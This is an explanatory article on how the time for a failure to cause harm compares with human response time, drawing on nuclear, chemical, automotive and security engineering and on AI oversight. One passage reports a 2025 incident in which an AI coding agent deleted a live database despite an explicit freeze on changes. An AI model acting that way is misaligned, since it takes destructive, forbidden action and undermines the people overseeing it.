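# Time to Harm and Human Response Time in Automated Systems

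## What does it mean for harm to outrun human response?

When an automated system goes wrong, the damage takes time to build up, and the people in charge take time to respond. If the damage builds up faster than they can respond, they have little control over the system, even with a working off switch. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, against the comfortable belief of the day that people can always step in and change what machines do because people build them. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but argued that they might do so only after it had finished its work, too late to control it.

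Wiener gave two examples. In one, a driver sees a wall, but the car may hit it before he can react and stop. In the other, the owner of a bottle factory has set it to produce as much as possible. He goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to follow, and the owner could have stopped it on any day of those six months had he known. Wiener saw both cases as the same kind of trouble, which arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is slower.

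Both examples compare two lengths of time. *Time to harm* is the time from the start of a failure until it has done serious or irreversible damage, supposing that nobody and nothing intervenes. *Response latency* is the total time people need to notice the failure, work out what it is, decide what to do, act, and have the action take effect. The difference is the *time margin*:

time margin = time to harm − response latency

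If the margin is negative, people act too late. Wiener does not say how long the factory could overproduce before it ruined its owner, but suppose it was four months. The owner needed six months to find out, so his margin would have been minus two months even if he had then stopped the factory immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. At that speed, the car reaches the obstacle in 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 seconds. Suppose also that the driver needs 1.5 seconds to get a foot onto the brake, which is plausible, though measured times vary a good deal. The margin is then 1.33 − 1.5, or about −0.17 seconds, even without counting the time the brakes need to slow the car, so the car hits the obstacle at full speed.

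Now move the obstacle back to 60 metres. The driver touches the brake half a second before the car would have arrived, which looks like a positive margin. But if the brakes take 7 metres a second off the speed every second, the car needs about 64 metres to stop, and it has 15. It hits the obstacle at roughly 26 metres a second. This is why response latency has to run until the action takes effect. (Plain subtraction is a little crude here, since a braking car also takes longer to arrive; engineers have formulas that allow for this.)

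### Where the time goes

Response latency has five parts: noticing the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. Any one of them can take up nearly all the time, so shortening the total depends on knowing which one does.

The first part of the response is noticing the failure. The *detection time* runs from the start of the failure until someone knows that something is wrong. Wiener compared the lack of this knowledge to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient cannot stand up because the body sends back no information about its own position. Similarly, the factory owner has all the power he needs over the machine but does not know that he should use it.

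*What we can learn from a nuclear reactor* (Tim Harford, 2011) reports that four or five safety systems malfunctioned within the first 13 seconds of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Dozens of alarms were sounding in the control room. The operators knew that something was wrong but not what, so more alarms would not have helped. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who built a theory of accidents on this case, describes what followed in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators misdiagnosed the problem and made it worse by doing what they had been trained to do. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what the others had missed. Detection took only seconds, but the damage grew during the two hours it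 took to reach a correct diagnosis.

Deciding to act can take longer than acting, even when the hazard is in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and got caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders went past him, with a marked stop button beside them. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing a button takes about a second. The rest of the delay came from people not understanding what was happening, not knowing about the button, or not thinking it was theirs to press, so better wiring would not have shortened it.

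In workplaces, the equivalent delay often comes from needing permission. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs to intervene: authority, the relevant skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with whoever else shares the job. If the overseer lacks authority, the response latency includes the time it takes to find someone who has it.

The means of acting also have to be within reach. Wiener retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop until his master comes back just in time. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Once someone acts, the action still has to work. A vehicle, for example, needs distance to stop after the driver brakes. Where many parties each control a piece of a system,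 as Perez points out for AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions on files, accounts or other systems), stopping the activity at one point may leave it running somewhere else.

### When the clock starts

A time to harm means little unless we know when the count began. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) illustrates this with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck while going up the Mississippi near New Orleans. The wreck stood about a foot too high, and the crew could feel at most a slight jar. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster. It then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

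The crew had as long as the oil took to travel if the time is counted from the scrape, but no time if it is counted from the first sign anyone could have read correctly, which was the explosion. An investigator could honestly report either figure, but the two would give readers opposite ideas of whether the crew was to blame.

Time to harm and response latency, as defined above, are both measured from the failure. Another starting point would give the same margin, provided both quantities use it. Suppose a fault shows no sign for 8 minutes, then triggers an alarm, and does serious damage 10 minutes after it began. Operators need 5 minutes to respond to the alarm. Measured from the start of the fault, the margin is 10 − (8 + 5) = −3 minutes. Measured from the alarm, it is 2 − 5 = −3 minutes. Subtracting the 5-minute response, counted from the alarm, from the 10 minutes to harm, counted from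 the fault, gives a margin of +5 minutes, even though the operators will be three minutes late. This mistake is easy to make because engineers can calculate how fast a fault develops and drills measure how fast people react to a signal, but neither measures the time between the fault and the alarm.

A third possible starting point is the point of no return, the last moment at which action could still prevent the harm, though this is really a deadline. For the car, that point was 64 metres before the obstacle, which came into view only at 40 metres. Even a driver with no reaction time would have hit it, at about 18 metres a second instead of 30. Some harms that look like failures of human speed can no longer be prevented by the time anyone could know of them, and a faster response can only make them less severe.

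Reducing the harm from a failure that people can't prevent can still be worth a lot. Perrow notes in his article that when the Teton dam in Idaho failed, people had a few hours' warning, and only a few died. The time margin was negative for the dam but positive for the people living below it. Each kind of harm a system can do has its own time margin.

The most useful distinction here is between harm that people can undo and harm that they cannot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, despite an explicit freeze on changes in its instructions. No one could have reacted in time to prevent the deletion, but the data was recovered from a stored snapshot. The loss would have become permanent only when the last good copy disappeared. Backups don't give people more time to prevent a deletion, but they can turn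 the margin for preventing permanent loss from negative to comfortably positive, as long as someone notices before the copies expire.

Many harms can be only partly reversed. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) considers a system that picks out people for arrest. An officer who reviews the case can have a wrongly identified suspect released, but the suspect does not get back the hours in custody. Calling the error "reversible" because the suspect can be released ignores this lost time, which does not show up in the records.

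### Tight coupling

Perrow calls the property that leaves operators short of time *tight coupling*. Coupling is how directly and quickly a failure in one part of a system affects the others. *Normal Accidents* lists what makes it tight. Processes "cannot wait or stand by until attended to"; a reaction in a chemical plant continues whether or not the operator is ready. The steps come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the product, so nobody can rearrange the work to get around a broken part. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. People can often improvise a substitute in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on the buffers that the designers planned. Some improvisation is still possible. At Three Mile Island, the operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a reactor core, and although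 one soon failed, the other ran for days.

Perrow distinguished coupling from interactive complexity, the tendency of parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. He described a dam as simple and tightly coupled. When it fails, everyone can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Tight coupling reduces the time margin mostly by shortening the time to harm, while complexity reduces it mostly by lengthening diagnosis. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its margin is reduced in both ways.

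*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts most of this description but rejects Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. It argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because designers can often loosen the coupling. It gives the example of air traffic control, which keeps aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone.

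Perrow did not, however, provide a way to tell whether one system is more tightly coupled than another. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins complained that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small class of accidents. John Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* cites Hopkins on the lack of any criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. The complaint is fair, because Perrow's best-known chart places dams, power grids, universities and some twenty other systems between "loose" and "tight" on an axis with no units. A reader who disagrees with his placement of railways has no measurement to check it against.

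Researchers have tried to fix this. Sammarco describes a study of oil refineries by Wolf, who built a complexity index from the numbers of process units, pipes and junctions. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. In Sammarco's own experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system and found the complex versions less predictable and harder to use. This is progress, but both studies measured complexity, and neither measured how long an operator has to respond.

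The time margin partly measures tight coupling. It has a unit, anyone can check an estimate against what happened, and it allows a comparison between a chemical reactor and a bottle factory. It captures the two features of tight coupling that are about time, processes that cannot wait and a lack of slack. It captures the fixed sequence and the single route only indirectly, through the extra minutes people lose when they have no workaround. Each margin also applies to one failure in one system with one crew, so no single number can describe a whole plant. The most serious gap concerns the failures at the center of Perrow's theory, which interact in ways nobody foresaw. Nobody can calculate their time to harm in advance, so an estimate from known failures is at best a guide to them, and probably an optimistic one.

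### In the loop and on the loop

Two common terms describe a person's role in an automated system. With a *human in the loop*, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. In an example from datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, software checks the documents in an application for social benefits and drafts a decision, then an employee decides and signs. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The portal's examples include fraud detection, where there are too many cases for a person to approve each one.

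When a system waits for approval, its action can do no harm until somebody approves it, so the reviewer can take a minute or a week. If the system instead acts under supervision, harm can occur before the supervisor responds, so the supervisor is useful only if the time margin is positive.

Waiting for a person to approve an action can itself cause harm, and in a tightly coupled process it usually does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the case of a computer that is leaking data to an attacker. By the time a person has approved cutting it off, the data may be gone. The same work describes how organisations remove approval steps even where the delay is tolerable. When a program can repair a flaw in seconds, human approval becomes the bottleneck, and sooner or later it is dropped. The person moves from approving each action to watching a stream of them, and then to reading a summary afterwards.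 Harm can then occur before the person responds, even if they respond as quickly as before.

Whether a person is on the loop therefore depends partly on speed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents that uses the OECD's categories, classifies a case as "on the loop" only if a person was monitoring the system and could intervene. If the action took effect with nobody reviewing it or able to stop it, the human was out of the loop. By that test, someone who needs a minute to respond to a system that does its damage in a second is out of the loop, even if they have a stop button.

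## How can the gap be measured?

Perrow's chart has no units, but engineers need numbers to decide whether a safety valve or a night guard is fast enough. Engineers in at least four fields (chemical plants, cars, nuclear power and computer security) arrived at nearly the same inequality, in which the time to harm must exceed the response latency. They gave the two quantities different names and measured them from different starting points.

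### One inequality in four fields

Chemical engineers call the time to harm *process safety time*. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* (EEMUA is an association of companies that use industrial equipment) gives the definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics. It is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. IEC 61511 applies the idea to refineries and chemical plants, where a safety function is typically a sensor, a logic unit and a valve that shuts off the flow when, say, the pressure gets too high. The requirement, which has to hold even under the worst conditions, is

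response time of the safety function < process safety time

The valve can't use all of the process safety time, because the safety function doesn't start until the process reaches the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refiners, splits the process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time left after it. Suppose the pressure in a vessel is normally 10 bar, a fault makes it rise by 1 bar a minute, and the vessel can withstand 16 bar. The process safety time is then six minutes. If the trip point is 14 bar, four of those minutes pass before the safety function starts, and a valve that takes three minutes to close will be a minute late. Lowering the trip point to 12 bar would give the valve four minutes but cause more false shutdowns.

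An engineer who works on these standards says in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* that the official definition only partly helps in deciding how fast the equipment must be, and describes a proposed new term, maximum equipment response time. Dearden warns in *Specifying SIF Response Time* that deposits can slow valves and temperature sensors over time, so a safety function must still meet its limit at the end of its service life. If a valve takes 20 seconds to close when new and that time grows by 10% a year, it takes 52 seconds after ten years.

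Engineers disagree about whether a safety instrumented function can include a person. Kenexis describes a long-running committee dispute over an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button. Ed Marszal, who runs the firm, argues that this doesn't count as a safety instrumented function because there is no automatic loop. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a person's response time is much harder to determine than a valve's.

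Car makers work with much shorter times. The standard ISO 26262, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The engineer who writes as nvdungx sets out the rule that goes with it:

fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

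The reaction time runs until the car is in a safe state. For unintended acceleration, *FTTI* (2024) gives an illustrative interval of 500 milliseconds. The driver in the earlier example needed 1.5 seconds just to reach the brake, so the car's electronics have to handle a fault like this.

The 500 milliseconds depend on a judgement about when the hazard begins. Suppose the fault adds 3 metres a second to the car's speed every second. After half a second the car is nearly 40 centimetres ahead of where it should be, and after a full second it is 1.5 metres ahead. Whether either is hazardous depends on the distance to the car in front. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers can record the moment of the fault exactly, but currently rely on subjective judgement to time the start of the hazard. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process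 for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, with very little guidance on how.

The chip maker Texas Instruments notes that the interval used for cars is similar to process safety time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* calls it unfortunate that the standards never settled on common terms.

Nuclear engineers have given the most thought to people. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2007, deals with jobs that operators do by hand outside the control room during a fire. The *time available* runs from the cue for an action until the harm occurs if nobody takes it, and the rule is

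time available > diagnosis time + implementation time

Diagnosis includes the decision to act. Implementation includes fetching keys and tools, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked. Neither includes the time a fire smoulders unnoticed, so analysts have to subtract that time before they make the comparison. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* avoids the problem by measuring time from the reactor's shutdown or the start of the fire and counting the delay until the cue separately.

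The NRC also distinguishes a *feasible* action from a *reliable* one. An action that a crew completes in time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can complete it repeatedly under varying conditions. In a real fire, a crew that passed a drill may face a locked door, a stiff handwheel, or smoke that requires breathing masks. In 2004 an expert panel estimated how much extra time would cover such problems. Its results suggested a factor of two, so a job that takes 10 minutes in a drill would need 20 minutes available. The NRC published the panel's reasoning as an illustration and warned against using the factor everywhere.

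Regulators also use the comparison to decide whether a person should perform an action. NRC's *Item B-17* describes how some American reactors of the 1970s relied on operators to rearrange the emergency cooling after a pipe break, in a time that depended on the size of the break. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set time tests for such actions. If an action failed the test, the designers had to automate it or change the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these tests as simple rules for early design work, with conservative margins. The margins needed to be conservative because, according to an early NRC account of the standard, its writing group recognised that it lacked an adequate database when it set interim response times.

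The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the current edition, covers how to validate and track operators' response times. *Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advises that a plant's engineered systems should keep it safe for about 30 minutes after the first indication without relying on anyone to act. *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002) describes a model by Toshiyuki Inagaki that gives a task to automation when the pilot can't respond effectively in the time available, and to the pilot otherwise.

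In computer security the rule comes from the consultant Winn Schwartau. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out a way of judging defences by time, which comes down to

P > D + R

where P is the time a protective barrier holds, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. Schwartau illustrates it with robbers who smash the window of a jewellery shop. The alarm company and the police need 121 seconds between them to get a car to the shop. Ordinary glass gives P = 0, so the robbers have about two minutes. Reinforced glass that held for three minutes would satisfy the rule.

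The same logic applies to guards and fences. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, recommends that the barriers around an asset together delay an intruder, after he is first detected, for as long as the guards need to arrive. A fence he climbs before any sensor detects him does not count toward this delay.

The estimate is much less dependable when there is an opponent. A burglar can shorten P by bringing a better hammer or lengthen D by cutting the alarm wire, whereas a chemical reaction doesn't speed up when engineers install a faster valve. Schwartau therefore called protection unmeasurable and proposed measuring detection plus reaction instead, as the time a network is exposed.

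### Why averages mislead

All four rules compare one number with another, but both quantities vary. Suppose a failure does serious harm after 60 seconds and the median response takes 30. That leaves a 30-second margin for the median response, but some responses can take too long. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side, because a person can be several minutes slower than the median but can't be more than 30 seconds faster.

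A *lognormal* distribution has this shape: the logarithms of the times follow the ordinary bell curve. If their standard deviation is 0.8 (using natural logarithms), about two thirds of responses take between 13 and 67 seconds. The chance of a late response is then

P(response > 60 seconds) = 1 − Φ(ln(60/30) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(0.87) ≈ 19%

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. People act too late almost one time in five. Using the mean instead of the median would not have revealed the problem, since the mean response takes about 41 seconds.

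Lowering the figure to 1% takes a large change. If response times stayed the same, the harm would have to take 193 seconds to occur instead of 60. If the harm still took 60 seconds, the median response time would have to fall to about 9 seconds. Alternatively, the standard deviation could fall from 0.8 to 0.3, which would eliminate most of the very slow responses without changing the median. Training aimed at the slowest crews may therefore help more than training that makes everyone slightly faster.

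The time to harm varies too. If it is also lognormal, with a median of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a late response rises from 19% to 23%. This assumes that the time to harm and the response time are independent, but they may well not be. A violent failure can do damage sooner and also set off more alarms, which slows diagnosis. If the logarithms of the two times have a correlation of −0.5, the chance is 27%.

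### The human cognitive reliability correlation

In 1984 G. W. Hannaman and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a method for nuclear plants, the *human cognitive reliability correlation* (HCR), for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American power companies. It gives the probability that a crew has still not responded after time t:

P(t) = exp{−[(t/T½ − C) / B]^β}

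T½ is the crew's median response time. An analyst starts with a nominal median, from a simulator or from expert judgement, and adjusts it for experience, stress and the quality of the controls:

T½ = nominal median × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

The constants B, C and β depend on whether the behaviour is skill-based (practised and almost automatic), rule-based (following a procedure) or knowledge-based (working out the answer from an understanding of the plant).

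In Hannaman's example, a reactor has failed to shut down automatically, and the crew has 79 seconds to shut it down by hand. The nominal median response time is 25 seconds, which stress raises by 28% to 32 seconds. The table gives the constants and the resulting chance that the crew does not respond in time, assuming the same 32-second median for each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | B | C | β | No response after 79 seconds |
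|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 13% |

Hannaman treated the action as skill-based. Classifying it as rule-based would make the figure about twenty times higher for the same times. The skill-based figure would also rise, from 0.3% to 2%, if the true median were 40 seconds instead of 32.

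Later in the 1980s EPRI tested the correlation with crews in the simulators of eight nuclear plants. In the revised method, HCR/ORE (the second part stands for Operator Reliability Experiments), it dropped the three kinds of thinking. It sorted actions by the type of cue instead, and replaced the curve with a lognormal one:

P(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T½) / σ)

The 19% above comes from this formula. The average log standard deviation σ ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 across types of action and reactor. It was smallest for actions that crews take after a reading crosses a set limit, and largest for actions that they must take before the reading reaches the limit, which require more judgement. A crew with twice its median time available would be late 3% of the time at the smallest σ and 18% at the largest. The expert panel's factor of two could therefore be more than some actions need and too little for others.

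The NRC reviewed HCR/ORE in 2006 and found problems with its data and formula. EPRI's data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether response times really are lognormal. Crews at different plants differed significantly, which makes it risky to use one plant's median response time for another, and operators mostly don't know their own times when asked. The formula has no term for training or procedures, which could change both the median and the spread, and it treats the time available as exactly known. The same review mentions simulator studies in which the slowest performance took up to 20 times as long as the fastest.

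The method also measures only whether people respond, not whether they respond correctly. It would not have detected a problem with the Three Mile Island operators, who acted promptly on a wrong diagnosis. The calculation can still be useful despite these limitations, but nobody should take a result like 0.3% literally.

More data may not produce one universal curve relating time to reliability. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) reports from Japanese experiments that the relation depends on the accident and the type of crew. One alternative is to estimate the total response time by adding up the times of smaller steps. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) examines how long the elementary steps of an operator's task take.

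### When damage feeds on itself

So far we have treated a response as either in time or late. But in many failures, such as a fire or a computer worm, the damage grows faster the more of it there is. If it doubles every 10 seconds, stopping it after 60 seconds leaves 2⁶ = 64 times the initial damage. Stopping it 10 seconds earlier would halve the total.

For this kind of growth,

time to harm = doubling time × log₂(serious damage / initial damage)

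Making the initial fault smaller helps little. If a fault doubles every 10 seconds, halving its initial size delays harm by 10 seconds, and making it a thousand times smaller delays harm by about 100 seconds. Slowing the growth helps much more, because if the fault takes twice as long to double, the time to harm also doubles.

Growth in damage also makes the slowest human responses far more harmful. With the lognormal times above, the median response of 30 seconds leaves 8 times the initial damage, while the slowest 5% of responses take more than 112 seconds and leave over 2,000 times the initial damage. Mathematically, the average damage is infinite. Real damage stops when nothing is left to destroy, but the slowest few responses still account for most of the expected loss.

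People can't always stop a failure with one action. Sometimes they have to keep correcting it, as a driver does in a skid, and each correction responds to how things stood a moment ago. A simple model is

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Here x is the size of the problem, x′ is its rate of change, a is its natural growth rate, k is the strength of the correction, and T is the delay. A problem that doubles every 10 seconds has a = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069 per second.

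If k is less than a, the correction is weaker than the growth and the problem keeps growing. If k is too large, the correction continues after the problem has gone and creates a new problem in the opposite direction, and the swings get bigger. A workable k must lie between these limits, and if the delay is long enough, no such k exists.

To find out when, look for the borderline cases, in which x neither grows nor dies away. One is a constant x, which requires k = a. The other is a steady oscillation. Putting x = e^(iωt) into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

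k·cos(ωT) = a and k·sin(ωT) = ω

Dividing one by the other gives tan(ωT) = ωT / (a·T). The tangent of an angle between zero and a quarter turn is larger than the angle, so a solution with ωT in that interval exists only if a·T is less than 1. Then every k between a and a/cos(ωT) brings the problem under control. This range of k shrinks to zero as a·T approaches 1, and no k works once a·T reaches 1.

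For a problem that doubles every 10 seconds, the limit on delay is T = 1/0.069, or about 14.4 seconds. With a delay of 5 seconds, the correction strength k can be anything from 1 to 3.9 times the growth rate. At 12 seconds the range narrows to between 1 and 1.3 times, so correcting slightly too strongly makes the problem worse. At 15 seconds, even an operator who follows this rule perfectly will lose control.

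The limit on continuous correction doesn't apply to a one-time shutdown, which removes the growth instead of having to keep balancing it. Someone who switches the system off after 60 seconds has an a·T of about 4.2, far above that limit, but the shutdown still works and can't overshoot. It requires that 64 times the initial damage is tolerable, which is the ordinary time margin, and that the system has a safe off state, which some systems don't.

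In theory, prediction can also overcome the limit. A controller with a good model can calculate how large the problem will be when the next correction arrives, allowing for corrections already on their way, and choose the correction to match. With a perfect model, this works for any delay. Even a crude forecast based on the problem's rate of change as well as its size lets a controller handle a·T up to 2.

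Prediction errors grow along with the problem. If the problem doubles every 10 seconds, an error in the first measurement becomes 8 times larger over a 30-second delay and 64 times larger over 60 seconds. If the true doubling time is 9 seconds, the problem grows to 102 times its original size in a minute. A model that assumes 10 seconds predicts only 64 times, so the correction is much too small. No model can predict a new disturbance that begins after the last observation, and that disturbance will grow for the whole delay before any correction reaches it.

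### Stein's warning

The best-known account of such limits is *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers by the aircraft-control specialist Gunter Stein (1989). Stein warned that engineers were building more and more systems that diverge too fast for manual control, and that the mathematics they used kept them from seeing the danger. The printed version (Stein, 2003) uses bandwidth instead of the delay used in the model above. Bandwidth is roughly the fastest back-and-forth motion a controller can follow accurately. People can follow about 2 cycles a second, which is enough to balance a long broomstick upright on one hand but not a short stick, because it falls too fast.

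Stein's argument rests on a law that Hendrik Bode found for feedback systems. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback magnifies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that S below 1 is an improvement and S above 1 makes things worse. If the system has one unstable motion, which grows at rate p, then over all frequencies

∫ ln S(ω) dω = π·p

Improving a controller's performance at one frequency worsens it at another, and the net loss is larger when the instability is faster. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can move between frequencies but not remove. All of it has to fit within the available bandwidth Ω, so even the best controller, which spreads it evenly, has S = e^(πp/Ω). For a person balancing a 10-foot stick, S is about 1.6. It rises to about 3.2 for an 18-inch stick and about 17 for a 3-inch stick, at which point the slightest imperfection brings the stick down.

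The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was as unstable at some speeds as a 1-foot stick balanced upright. A disturbance doubled in about 0.12 seconds, so the pilot depended on computers to keep the aircraft stable. If the controller of such an aircraft fails, Stein remarks, "you eject or you die". Fuselage bending and the computers' sensor sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians a second, less than seven times the instability's growth rate of 6 per second. Stein's rule of thumb is that the bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the military's safety margins, and Bode's law shows that none was possible. The X-29 flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident, so the limit left a thin safety margin but did not make disaster certain.

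A controller's correction also has some maximum size, M. In the simple model, any problem larger than M/a keeps growing whatever the controller does. Limits on how fast the machinery can move have a similar effect. They contributed to the crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter in 1989, when its control surfaces couldn't move as fast as its computers commanded. A second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

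Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in 1986. At low power, more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimates from the final surge that the growth rate was 1.5 to 2 per second, so the power doubled in less than half a second. A 10-foot broomstick falls about that fast, and people can balance one, but the reactor lacked enough corrective force. The operators had left only six to eight control rods in the core, although at least 30 were required. When the power rose, the controller drove in its available rods at full speed, which was too slow.

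The operators had also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein argues that these circuits would have acted early enough to save the plant, even late in the sequence of errors. This is less certain than it seemed in 1989, because a shutdown escapes the delay limit only if it stops the reaction from growing, and investigators later concluded that the graphite ends of the rods briefly strengthened the reaction as they went in.

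### What is hard to estimate

Response time is easier to measure than time to harm, because people can rehearse a response and time it. Rare slow responses are still hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that crews are late less than 1% of the time, a plant would need about 300 rehearsals with no late responses, and few plants will rehearse one accident that many times. Analysts extrapolate from a curve instead. THERP, an older method for estimating human error, has diagnosis curves that run to 1,500 minutes, although the NRC doubts that the underlying data support anything beyond about 60 minutes.

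Nobody can rehearse the time to harm in the same way, because that would mean letting the harm happen. Engineers can calculate the time instead if they understand the physics. In one NRC study, analysts simulated three kinds of reactor accident to find how much time operators would have to prevent core damage. They used best estimates, where earlier work had used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For a power grid, engineers can use an equation to calculate how fast the frequency falls after a power station goes offline. But in each case the analyst has to choose which failure to model, and the result depends on details such as the size of a broken pipe.

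Analysts have nothing to put into the simulation for a failure that nobody has seen before. They could assume the worst. For a fire, the NRC allows them to assume that everything in the area fails immediately, but if they assumed this for every conceivable failure, they would always conclude that people have no time to respond.

A better approach is to find a limit that holds whatever goes wrong. If an account can pay out at most $1,000 a minute and its owner can bear to lose $20,000, the time to harm is at least 20 minutes, even for a failure nobody has imagined. This works only if the failure can't also remove the limit, and only for kinds of harm that somebody thought to limit. Otherwise, engineers can use the method Schwartau suggested for networks, which is to measure detection time plus reaction time and estimate how much damage could build up in that period. They still have to guess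 how fast an unfamiliar failure would do damage, and if the damage grows exponentially, a modest error in that guess can change the estimate a hundredfold.

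## How quickly do people notice a fault and act?

Human response times measured since the nineteenth century range from about a fifth of a second to several hours. Most of this variation comes from whether people expect the signal and how much they have to work out before they can act, with little due to how fast they can move.

### From a fifth of a second to several hours

The fastest responses come from tests in which someone presses a button as soon as a shape appears on a screen. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that Francis Galton measured times below 190 milliseconds in young people in the nineteenth century. Its own test of 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 gave a mean of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age. The participants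 had a finger on the button and nothing to decide, so people supervising real systems will respond more slowly.

In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, Marc Green (2000) concluded from earlier studies that drivers need about 0.7 seconds to brake when they know exactly when the signal is coming, about 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly moves into their path. The foot travels the same distance each time, so the extra time is due to surprise.

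A driver who has handed control to the car must first take it back. Takeover time is usually measured from the car's request until the driver steers or brakes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of it. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

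Some of the longest times come from *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), which studied handovers with no emergency, so drivers had no reason to hurry. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, during which a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. The distracting task made responses slower and more variable.

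A driver who finishes reading a sentence before taking the wheel is slow by choice, so 25.7 seconds is a poor guide to how quickly drivers would respond in an emergency. But it matters for routine takeovers, when a car asks the driver to take control before it leaves the roads it can handle. If the car gives ten seconds' notice, some drivers will still be reading when the time runs out.

The averages also hide slow responses in urgent tests. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis pooled study means, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The standard deviation also rose with the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, for example, a distraction that raises the mean from 2 seconds to 4 raises the time two standard deviations above it from 4 seconds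 to 8. Much of this research uses simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* warns that times in real cars can differ substantially.

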